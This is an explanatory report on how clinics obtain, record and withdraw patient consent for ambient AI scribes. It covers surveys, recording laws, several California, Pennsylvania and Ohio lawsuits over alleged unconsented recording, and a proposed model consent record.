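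Gerke and Simon blame the framing. By presenting the scribe as normal, the staff turned an opt-in form into something closer to a default. The doctor's question also made XY justify the refusal, and a patient in that position might fear seeming difficult. Still, Temsah and colleagues recommend asking about a patient's worries, and doing so can clear up misunderstandings. A doctor can ask without pressuring the patient by first saying, "That's fine, I'll type."

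The case can't show how often this happens. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* reports that clinicians had to tell Stanford patients before starting a scribe, so those who didn't want one at their next visit could have declined it at the last one. More men (84%) than women (76%) wanted it again. Some of the reluctant patients may have changed their minds after trying it, and others may never have wanted it, but the survey didn't cover this.

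Asking people how much their doctor influences them doesn't settle the question either, since XY might well have said beforehand that a recommendation would make no difference. At the fracture clinic, 29 of 54 patients thought a clinician's recommendation would make no difference to their answer, 19 thought it would make them more likely to agree, and six thought it would make them less likely.

Asking for consent at the front desk takes the doctor out of the conversation, but patients may still feel other pressures. One New York internist expected patients' answers at check-in to vary with their health literacy and background. The consequences of refusing also matter, wherever patients are asked. *Regulating the drafting fiction* compares 74 official documents, of which 13 deal directly with AI scribes. Prince Edward Island gives clinicians a script that includes the words "you can say no"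 and a promise that care won't suffer. Ontario requires the same or similar care for patients who refuse. Few of the documents specify who will write the notes if a patient refuses, or whether the appointment will be longer. XY's form also promised that refusing wouldn't affect care, but nobody had worked out how to keep that promise.

### Who is worst placed to refuse

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who are relatively well placed to understand and refuse. The New York, Stanford and UC Davis surveys covered only English speakers, and patients had to be able to read and understand the fracture clinic's questionnaire. Patients who need an interpreter, are in crisis or lack the mental capacity to decide are largely missing.

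A patient who speaks through an interpreter hears the explanation second-hand and may be unable to read the note. The risk of error is also higher. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers staged English and Spanish consultations and found that scribes carried the interpreters' mistakes into the notes, where a patient who can't read English can't catch them. In New York, one patient with a strong accent asked his doctor, "Will this understand me?" The doctor admitted not knowing, which was more useful to the patient than a general assurance about accuracy, and left the scribe off.

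Patients in crisis lack time and calm. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), a study of AI recording in children's emergency care, points out that an emergency takes away what consent depends on, including time to reflect and real freedom to choose. Doctors sometimes presume consent when a life is at risk, or ask for it afterwards when a low-risk treatment can't wait. This reasoning applies poorly to recordings, because a child may need treatment within minutes but the note can be written without AI, and refusing later can't undo the recording of a family's voices and faces.

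Emergency departments haven't solved the problem of patients who can't give meaningful consent. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review of the research, describes such patients, who may be on a ventilator, confused or close to death, but leaves open what hospitals should do for them. Keeping the AI scribe off protects their privacy, but it also deprives doctors of help when they are busiest.

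Somebody else has to decide for patients who lack capacity. *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* mentions dementia and delirium, and quotes a junior doctor's view that some patients on the ward probably couldn't consent. A participant in Wales, weighing an incapacitated person's wishes against the benefits of AI, told Pruski and colleagues that they would still say no if the AI merely made things faster, but would reluctantly agree if it could do something no human could. By that test, an AI scribe would rarely justify overriding a known objection, because it mainly offers speed.

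Staff sometimes protect vulnerable patients by not asking them. In *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health*, a clinician said they would probably leave the scribe off for patients with delusions about people listening through devices, which seems right. Another clinician at first avoided asking some patients with eating disorders, expecting them to be less open, but then found that the scribe wasn't a barrier.

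*The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* suggests setting the rules by specialty, with stronger consent routines by default in psychiatry and sexual health. The New York figures on self-censorship support this. But the subject on which most patients expected to hold back was illicit activity, which can come up in any specialty, and XY's appointment was a routine visit.

Depending on one doctor can also make it harder for patients to refuse. Gerke and Simon point out that patients with limited insurance or no reliable transport may be unable to find another doctor, so they have more to lose from annoying the one they have.

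### Hollow consent or needless alarm

Fewer New York patients agreed once they knew more. Some may have said yes to the brief consent only because they didn't know that the helpful note-taking tool involved stored recordings and outside companies. Or the detail itself may have alarmed them. Clinics don't usually read patients a paragraph about data storage before sending their blood to a laboratory, and if they did, perhaps more patients would refuse the test.

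The patients' own answers favour the first explanation. At least half of those who agreed after the brief version didn't want the supplier to have their data, so the brief version had failed to address a preference they already held. Research on clinical trials also links extra information to better understanding. A 1998 review of 14 studies, which *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarises, found that more information and time to reflect tended to go with lower consent rates. More information also went with greater awareness that taking part was voluntary and that people could withdraw.

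The same review found signs of an optimal amount of detail about side effects, beyond which it overburdens people. A patient in *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy* said that people told about the AI might wonder, "Are two tubes being used? Is it twice as big?" Information of this sort leaves people with more false beliefs than before. The Duke experiment also slightly supports the alarm explanation, since readers rated doctors' own replies lower when a label credited the replies to AI.

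A high acceptance rate can't settle whether patients understand the choice and can refuse. *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital* (Godsey, Galloway and colleagues, 2026) covers the records of 9,522 patients whom staff at a Mayo Clinic hospital in Florida had asked to accept cameras and sensors in their rooms. Of these, 95.8% agreed, 1.9% refused or later withdrew, and 2.2% had no usable answer. The consent form also let the hospital and outside partners use the data to develop technology, partly in de-identified form.

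If patients in Florida feel at all like those in New York, many of that 95.8% either hadn't read that part or didn't think they could object to it. They may also have trusted the hospital or cared more about safety than privacy. Godsey and colleagues say the records can't be used to distinguish between these reasons. They add that some patients may have been filling out a routine form while ill, or feared that refusing would affect their care despite the form's assurance that it wouldn't. Patients aged 75 or over were the least likely to refuse (1.3%) and the most likely to have no usable answer (3.3%).

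A signed consent form may not protect an organisation that uses recordings for purposes the form doesn't cover. Gerke and Simon cite an American chiropractor whose patients had signed forms allowing him to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in persuading patients to pay for long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretapping law.

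Both explanations are probably true of some patients. The dispute still matters because it affects how a clinic should word its request. If detail merely alarms people, the clinic should add context, such as when it deletes the recording and how its practices compare with those of other services that handle patient data. If consent given after a brief explanation isn't meaningful, the clinic has to put the facts about data first and accept that more patients will say no. Neither possibility justifies leaving those facts out, since alarmed patients need them explained better.

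### A study that could tell them apart

Researchers would need to compare patients' decisions with what they believed and what they wanted, as well as with the wording they read. Some weeks before a visit, they could ask patients, among other questions about the clinic, whether they would let a company process a recording to write their notes and whether they would let it keep the recording. The researchers would then randomly assign each patient to one of four explanations of a real scribe:

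- a brief one
- a full one covering the AI, storage and the supplier
- one as long as the full version but with only harmless detail, such as how the microphone works
- the full one with context and a chance to ask questions

The patients would then make their actual decision. Afterwards, they would take a test designed to catch mistakes in both directions, such as thinking that no company is involved or that the recording goes to their employer. A week later, someone other than the doctor would go through all the facts with every patient, answer questions and ask whether they stood by their decision. The clinic would delete the recordings of anyone who wished they had refused.

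If consent to the brief version isn't meaningful, many patients who gave it should change their answer after the conversation. Patients who refused the full version should mostly keep to their answer, and should have told the researchers beforehand that they disliked the idea. If the detail alarms patients, the pattern should reverse. Patients given the full version should overestimate the risks, and many who refused should agree once someone answers their questions. The longer but harmless version would show whether patients refuse just because they have more to read.

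If one explanation led 10% of patients to change their answer and another led 20%, about 200 patients in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The follow-up conversation is the study's weak point because a friendly expert could talk patients into saying yes, just as a doctor can. Recording these conversations, with the patients' permission, would let others judge how neutral they were.

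### What meaningful consent requires

A clinic can assess its own consent process without waiting for that study. It could phone a few hundred recent patients, including some who refused, check its records and question its staff. The acceptance rate isn't a useful test, because it can be high whether or not the consent is meaningful. Each clinic would have to set its own pass marks, preferably before seeing the results.

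1. Patients hear about the AI before it starts. Ask them when they first knew, and count anyone who found out later as a failure.
2. Patients understand the main facts. The next day, ask them to explain in their own words what the AI did, who received their data, how long anyone keeps the data and whether a clinician checks the result. This is teach-back done after the visit, and *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites evidence that interactive methods of this kind improve understanding more than leaflets or videos do. In a survey of American trainee doctors that it also cites, only 17% routinely used it when explaining discharge plans.
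3. The person who asks can answer. Put the same questions to receptionists and clinicians, and compare their answers with the supplier's contract.
4. Patients know they can refuse. Ask what they think would have happened if they had said no.
5. Refusing costs little. Compare waiting times and the length of appointments for patients who refused and patients who accepted.
6. A refusal lasts. Find the patients who declined in advance but ended up with the AI, and ask them what changed their minds.
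7. Each yes covers one use. Ask separately about the AI and about the supplier's own use of the data. If nobody ever accepts one and refuses the other, the question probably isn't getting through.
8. Patients still speak freely. Ask anonymously whether they left anything out, and compare the answers with those of patients whose doctors typed the notes.
9. The results hold for the patients who are worst placed to refuse. Repeat the first eight tests for people who used an interpreter, came in as emergencies or have low health literacy.
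10. Nobody gives consent on paper only. For patients who lacked capacity, check that someone with the authority to decide did so in line with the patient's known wishes, or that the AI stayed off.

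## How consent is collected, recorded and withdrawn

A clinic can run most of those checks only if it has recorded what staff told each patient and how the patient answered. For an ambient scribe, that record may be a single sentence in the visit note. Patients in two California lawsuits allege that the sentence in their notes is false.

### Five ways to ask

| Method | Example | What the record can prove | How it fails |
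|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken question at the visit | Kaiser Permanente, UCSF Health | That the clinician noted a yes | Nobody can check the wording, or whether the clinician asked |
| Signed form | Mayo Clinic's room monitoring | That the patient signed a particular text on a particular day | Patients sign it among other paperwork, and it goes out of date |
| Annual form plus a spoken question | UC San Diego Health | A signed text for the year and a noted yes for the visit | The two answers can conflict |
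| Prompt in a portal or app | Alan's consent screen for Mo | The account, the time and, if the service kept a copy, the screen | A relative may be using the account, and the answer may not reach the consulting room |
| Logged objection | Scribes in the English NHS | That a patient refused | A blank entry can mean that the patient was content or that nobody told them |

Consent for AI scribes is most often spoken. After a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, Sisson's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* reported on what other local providers do. Kaiser Permanente said its care teams ask patients, and anyone with them, for permission. Rady Children's Hospital said clinicians in its pilot must get consent first. Scripps Health declined to discuss whether it uses a scribe.

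The doctor's wording matters because many patients will hear nothing else about the tool. Abridge, which supplies Sharp's scribe, suggests that doctors mention "a tool that records our conversation to help me write my clinical note" and then ask, "Is that okay with you?" A doctor who follows this script discloses the recording and asks for permission, but doesn't mention AI, Abridge or how long the audio is kept.

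UCSF Health in San Francisco tells patients on its website that the scribe is AI, that they can refuse or pause it at any time, that the hospital deletes recordings within 30 days, and that it doesn't use them for research or training. It advises patients, "If you prefer not to be recorded, just say so." A patient who hasn't read the page before the visit will know only what the doctor mentions.

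Spoken consent is also hard to prove. If the doctor asks before pressing record, the audio doesn't include the question, but asking afterwards means the scribe has already recorded someone who might refuse. One solution is to ask first, start the scribe, and then say aloud that the patient has agreed, so that the patient can correct the doctor on the recording. At UCSF, that evidence would last 30 days at most. A hospital could keep just those few seconds for longer if the patient agrees.

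A signed form provides a more lasting record of consent, and *Patient perspective on AI scribes* (Baum, 2026) offers a sample for doctors' practices to use. A weakness of such forms is that patients usually sign them with other paperwork. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Sisson that clinics should ask about recording separately. She also wants them to ask more than once and let patients withdraw their consent.

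UC San Diego Health uses both written and spoken consent for Nabla's AI scribe. Patients sign a form once a year, and at each visit the clinician must also get spoken consent from the patient and everyone else in the room. The form can include details that a doctor has no time to explain aloud, while the spoken question identifies patients who have changed their minds. The hospital still needs a rule for when the two conflict. If a patient signs in January and refuses in June, the refusal must override the form, and a receptionist who sees only the signed form shouldn't tell the doctor that the patient has agreed.

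A portal prompt records the time and wording of consent most exactly, but that record has to reach the person recording the visit on a phone. XY, the patient in Gerke and Simon's hypothetical case, refused at home but still ended up with a scribe because the staff treated the answer as a starting point for discussion. Staff also can't be sure who answered, since relatives often manage portal accounts for older patients and children.

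Services that run an AI scribe by default usually record only refusals. Adding an entry for "told, did not object" would distinguish patients who were told about the scribe and stayed silent from those who were never told.

### One-party and all-party recording laws

In parts of the United States, recording a visit with an AI scribe without first asking the patient aloud can break the law on recording conversations, even where health-privacy rules allow the AI. Under the *one-party* rule in federal wiretapping law, however, anyone taking part in a conversation may record it without telling the others, unless they do so to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Most states have a similar rule. A doctor who starts a scribe takes part in the conversation, so the doctor's own consent is normally enough under these rules.

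About a dozen states, including California, Pennsylvania and Washington, have *all-party* rules, which require everyone in a private conversation to consent to recording. That includes a daughter who came to help or an interpreter on speakerphone, so Kaiser Permanente and UC San Diego ask everyone in the room.

In some states that require all-party consent to recording, a clear announcement can satisfy the law without an opt-in. Washington's statute treats everyone else in the conversation as having consented once one person announces the recording in a reasonably effective way, provided the announcement is also recorded. California's Supreme Court said in 2006 that a business doesn't break the state's law if it tells callers at the outset that it is recording them. A clinic in either state that announces its AI scribe at the start of a visit, and stops if anyone objects, therefore has a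 good argument that it complies. The argument is much weaker for a clinic that relies on a poster, because it can't show that the patient saw it.

In the Californian case, a brokerage in Georgia, a one-party state, had recorded calls with clients in California. The court applied California's rule. A doctor in a one-party state who sees patients by video should therefore follow the law of the patient's state if it is stricter.

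In California, a person whose confidential conversation is recorded without consent can claim $5,000 per violation, or three times their actual losses if that is more. Few patients would sue alone over one visit, but Simpson explains in *Dressing old laws in class-action suits* that class actions let many people with small privacy harms share the cost of a case and seek a large penalty together. Lawyers have recently brought such cases against AI transcription services under federal and Californian wiretapping law.

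### The sentence in Saucedo's notes

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego Superior Court on 26 November 2025, in the best-known case against a health system. According to de Marco's *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, Saucedo says he learned of the recording only when he read the notes from his appointment that July. The notes stated that he had been told about the recording and had consented. He says neither happened.

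The complaint alleges that Abridge's software inserted such statements automatically and that the company's employees could review the audio. It estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients after it began using the scribe in April 2025. If a court certified a class of that size and awarded $5,000 for each patient, the total would be $500 million. That is a theoretical maximum, since many of those patients may well have agreed to be recorded. Saucedo also wants Sharp to correct the medical records.

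Sharp has declined to comment on the litigation. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* described the case as open in April 2026, and no ruling on the allegations had been reported by early December. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that tracks such suits, lists a second California case, Stewart v. Kurien, with the same allegation about false statements of consent.

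If Saucedo proves his claim, Sharp would have no way to tell from its notes which patients had consented. A sentence that software adds to every note is not evidence of consent, even when it is true. The audio might have shown who agreed, but according to the complaint, the clinic told Saucedo that the supplier would delete the file after about a month.

It is also unclear which version of a notice patients could have read. Abridge refers patients to their provider's privacy notice for information on how the provider handles their data. Sisson found that the privacy policy on Sharp's website was dated 14 April 2003, two decades before the hospital had an AI scribe.

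### Sutter Health and MemorialCare

On 8 April 2026, three patients sued two Californian health systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in federal court. *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use* (Hughes) reports that both systems used the AI scribe Abridge. The patients say they discussed sensitive matters without clear notice that an AI platform would record them and send the conversation outside the clinic.

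*Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed by Potter Handy for three named patients, alleges that the hospitals had no standard procedure for getting consent, didn't require clinicians to follow a script, and gave no reliable visual or sound signal that a recording was under way. The proposed class would include patients whom the hospitals recorded "despite declining consent", but the three named patients make a different allegation, that they didn't know about the recording.

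Potter Handy also argues that California's medical confidentiality law required a written authorisation before the hospitals sent anything to Abridge. The authorisation would have to include the recipient, the purpose, a description of the information, a duration and a notice that patients could revoke it. However, the same law lets providers share records without authorisation with companies that process medical data for them, and a scribe supplier that only produces notes seems to be such a company. The hospitals could use this as a defence, but it would be weaker if the supplier also used the recordings to improve its models. The complaint suggests that the supplier may have done so, but only "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they expect to support with evidence later.

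The federal claim faces a different obstacle. The doctors took part in the conversations and had agreed to the recording, so the patients would probably have to show that the hospitals recorded them in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong.

If the patients win on the Californian claims, the case would show the risk of leaving consent to each clinician's habits. Some doctors will have asked and some won't, and without a standard record the hospital can't defend those who did. Alston & Bird, another law firm, sees the suit as a sign of growing litigation risk for health systems, which better consent procedures could reduce.

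### Allegheny Health Network and Dayton Children's

A Pennsylvania class action concerning Allegheny Health Network and its parent company, Highmark Health, alleges that health-care providers' use of AI breaks the state's wiretapping law, according to *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor’s office* (O’Brien, 2026). O'Brien reported the case on 5 November 2026, and no ruling had been reported a month later. Because Pennsylvania requires consent from all parties, the health system may need evidence of consent from each person in each recorded conversation. If the patients prove their claim, a record covering only the patient, or only the launch of the tool, would not be enough.

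Highmark is also an insurer, so the purpose of a recording is especially important. The partnership announced by Abridge (2025) covered notes and a planned product for *prior authorisation*, the insurer's approval of a treatment in advance, that would work during the conversation itself. A patient who agrees to help with the doctor's notes hasn't obviously agreed to help with an insurance decision. Whether or not the lawsuit raises this point, a consent record that contains only "agreed to AI scribe" wouldn't show whether the patient had agreed to both uses.

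Van Alstin reported on 29 November 2026, in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, that a parent of two patients had sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio in federal court over its AI scribe supplier's use of recordings. The parent alleges that the supplier, Abridge, used recordings to improve its own products, that the hospital didn't properly ask parents about this, and that nobody told the family about the scribe at all. The children's care included mental health services. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. Van Alstin describes the case as already having class-action status, but courts normally decide that long after a case begins, so it is safer to treat it as a proposed class action.

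Ohio requires only one party to consent to a recording, so the recording itself may have been lawful even if no parent agreed to it. The claims about product improvement may therefore matter more than the claim about recording. Abridge said in 2020 that it had trained its models on 10,000 hours of conversations from patients who had given informed consent. Sisson couldn't establish whether it also trains on conversations from its hospital clients, and the company didn't respond to a request for comment. If the parent proves the allegations, consent to the scribe would be no defence for a use that wasn't mentioned when consent was requested, and the hospital would need to record separate consent for each purpose.

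All five health systems facing these lawsuits use Abridge, but that doesn't show that its product is worse than others. Suppliers often announce their large clients, and Fisher Phillips' *New class action targets healthcare AI recordings* warns that patients' lawyers can use those customer lists to find health systems to sue.

### A patient who asked for the recording

An AI scribe was running during Gail Renee Raphael's last visit with her primary care doctor, a telehealth appointment in March 2026, according to Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*. She later tried to get the recording, but in Raphael v. Mantei, a judge in Clark County, Washington, ruled that she had no right to it. The judge held that the audio served an administrative purpose and was like handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association, which supported the clinic's side.

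Comparing the recording to a doctor's jottings is reasonable if it is only a step towards the note. Doctors throw away their jottings, and a clinic that had to supply every recording would have a reason to keep them all for longer, which many patients wouldn't want. But a recording contains everything the patient said, not only what the doctor chose to write down. It may also be the only independent evidence of whether the doctor asked for consent. Washington law requires the announcement that a conversation is being recorded to be part of the recording.

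The ruling comes from one county court and doesn't bind judges elsewhere, but UCSF takes a similar position in California. It tells patients that it can't give them a copy because the recording isn't part of the official record, and it generally doesn't let them make their own. A UCSF patient who doubts the note therefore has no audio to compare it with, while an English patient can ask for the recording if the clinic still has it.

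The ruling could be easier to accept if clinics gave patients something else to check, such as the audio of the doctor asking for consent or a copy of the consent record.

### A model consent record

A useful record would let someone who wasn't in the room reconstruct what the patient agreed to. Ruth, the imaginary patient with high blood pressure and low mood, comes in to talk about depression and agrees to the scribe. Her record might look like this:

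| Field | Ruth's entry | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Ruth, for herself | Whether a parent, carer or legal representative answered |
| Who else was present | Her sister, who also agreed | Whether the clinic met an all-party rule |
| Who asked | Her doctor | Who can be questioned about it later |
| When | Asked 10:02, recording began 10:03 | Whether the answer came first |
| Wording | Scribe explanation, version 4, in English, copy kept | What Ruth heard or read |
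| Tool and supplier | Product and version, its maker, and the company that hosts the model | Who received her data |
| Purposes | Notes: yes. Supplier's product improvement: no. Insurance approval: not asked | What the yes covers |
| How she answered | Spoken, with a short clip kept at her agreement | Whether there is evidence beyond the note |
| Expiry | End of this visit | Whether the answer still applies next month |
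| Changes | None yet | When she withdrew, what she wanted deleted, and who confirmed it |

Software can fill in the time, the version and the supplier, but it mustn't fill in the patient's answer, as Saucedo alleges it did at Sharp. The scribe could stay off until someone records the patient's yes, but a doctor who has to tick a box to start work may tick it without asking. The clinic can check its records for this. If all of one doctor's patients seem to have agreed within a second of the doctor opening the app, the doctor probably isn't asking them.

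Refusals belong in the same record as consents, with the same fields, and patients shouldn't have to give a reason. Each purpose should start as "not asked", because a default of "yes" records consent the patient hasn't given. FHIR, the standard many hospitals use to exchange health data, already has a consent format that can hold the status, dates, people involved and permitted purposes. A consent in that format can control the scribe directly, whereas a sentence in the note works only if someone reads it.

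The consent record is also sensitive. An entry showing that Ruth turned the scribe off during a visit about depression reveals private information to anyone who can open it, so the clinic should limit access to the record as it does for the visit note.

### When to ask again

An obvious test of whether a clinic must go back to a patient is whether everything it told them is still true, but this test fails when the wording was vague. If the clinic told Ruth that one named company would process the recording and that her doctor would check the note, it has to go back to her when either changes. Abridge's suggested script would remain true if the hospital replaced Abridge with another company, kept the audio for ten years or let the supplier train its AI on it.

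A better test for asking again is whether any fact that patients care about has changed, even if the original wording didn't mention it. Nearly all the New York patients cared how a clinic uses the audio, where it goes and who can access it. By this test, a clinic doesn't need to ask again when the supplier updates its model but uses it for the same job with the same data. It should check that the notes are still accurate and record the new version, since a patient may later want to know which version wrote a mistaken note.

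A clinic should ask patients for consent again when it changes supplier, because new people will have access. If it relies on notice, it should at least tell patients before the next recording. The same applies if the existing supplier moves the work to another company's model. The clinic should also ask again if it extends storage or if clinicians stop reviewing the AI's output.

Patients need to be asked separately about every new purpose, and the new use should stay off until they agree. If Highmark's insurance product began drawing on conversations that patients had allowed to be used for notes, a general announcement about improved services wouldn't be enough. Consent should also lapse when the person who gave it no longer has the authority to decide, for example when a child whose parent agreed becomes an adult.

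Asking for consent again is easy if the clinic asks at every visit, because staff only have to change the script. It is harder with an annual form. If UC San Diego replaced Nabla in March, patients who signed in January would have agreed to a different company's product, and the hospital would need new forms or a fuller spoken explanation until the old forms expired.

### Ruth changes her mind

At 10:14, Ruth starts talking about something she has told nobody else, and asks the doctor to turn off the scribe. She also wants the clinic to delete the 11 minutes it has already recorded.

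The doctor can stop the microphone immediately, but the audio already recorded is harder to delete because it is probably on the supplier's servers by then. UCSF promises to delete all recordings within 30 days, whether or not a patient asks. *Sharp HealthCare Sued Over AI Scribe, Patient Consent*, a Medscape report, describes an allegation in Saucedo's case that nobody could delete the recording for 30 days, although the clinic offered to remove or change the note. A hospital that wants to delete Ruth's audio the same day has to choose a product that allows it and put the requirement in the contract.

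Before deleting the audio, the clinic should check whether Ruth wants it as evidence. A patient who suspects that the recording began too early may want it deleted but also need it to prove that it did. If she is likely to sue, the clinic may have a legal duty to keep it.

The transcript contains nearly everything in the audio and is easier to search. The clinic can delete it along with the audio, but only if someone remembers that it exists. A promise to delete "recordings" may not cover transcripts, so the consent wording should name both.

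If the scribe has already produced a draft, the doctor can discard it and write the note by hand. Ruth can withdraw from the AI but not from having a medical record, so the doctor still has to write down the symptoms and the treatment. That includes what Ruth said before 10:14, though the note doesn't need to contain her exact words.

Once the doctor signs the note, patients usually can't have it deleted, because clinics have to keep medical records for years. American patients can instead ask for a correction, which UW Medicine, a health system in Seattle, lists among patients' rights under HIPAA. The hospital normally has 60 days to respond and can refuse if it considers the note accurate and complete, but the patient can then add a statement of disagreement. Ruth could use this right to challenge a false statement that she consented. After a correction, the old version usually stays in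 the system's history, where staff with the right access can still find it.

Even after the supplier deletes the original file, copies can remain in its backups, in logs that engineers use to find faults, and with the company that hosts the model. HIPAA requires the hospital's contract to cover what happens to patient data when the contract ends, but that doesn't help Ruth while the hospital is still a customer. The contract should also require the supplier to act on one patient's withdrawal, pass it to its subcontractors, and confirm when the last backup will expire. Potter Handy's complaint alleges that patients of Sutter and MemorialCare had no reliable way to stop the processing or have their conversations deleted.

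If the supplier has removed Ruth's name and other identifying details and added her text to a larger collection, it may no longer be able to find it. This gives her some privacy, but it also means she can't withdraw the text. If the supplier kept a link between each patient and their text, it could remove hers before the next round of training.

After training a model on a patient's words, the supplier could retrain it without them, which is expensive, or use techniques meant to remove the influence of particular data, which aren't guaranteed to remove every trace. Regulators can go further and require a company to delete its models, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app company that had built facial-recognition models with users' pictures. But the Commission had accused Everalbum of misleading its users, and a single patient who withdraws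 consent can't expect a supplier to scrap its model.

This does not affect Ruth, because her record shows that she said no to product improvement. For patients who said yes, the supplier could wait 30 days before using a recording for training and keep a list of which recordings went into which model. A patient who withdrew during those 30 days would be no worse off for having agreed, and one who withdrew later could at least find out which models were trained on their recordings.
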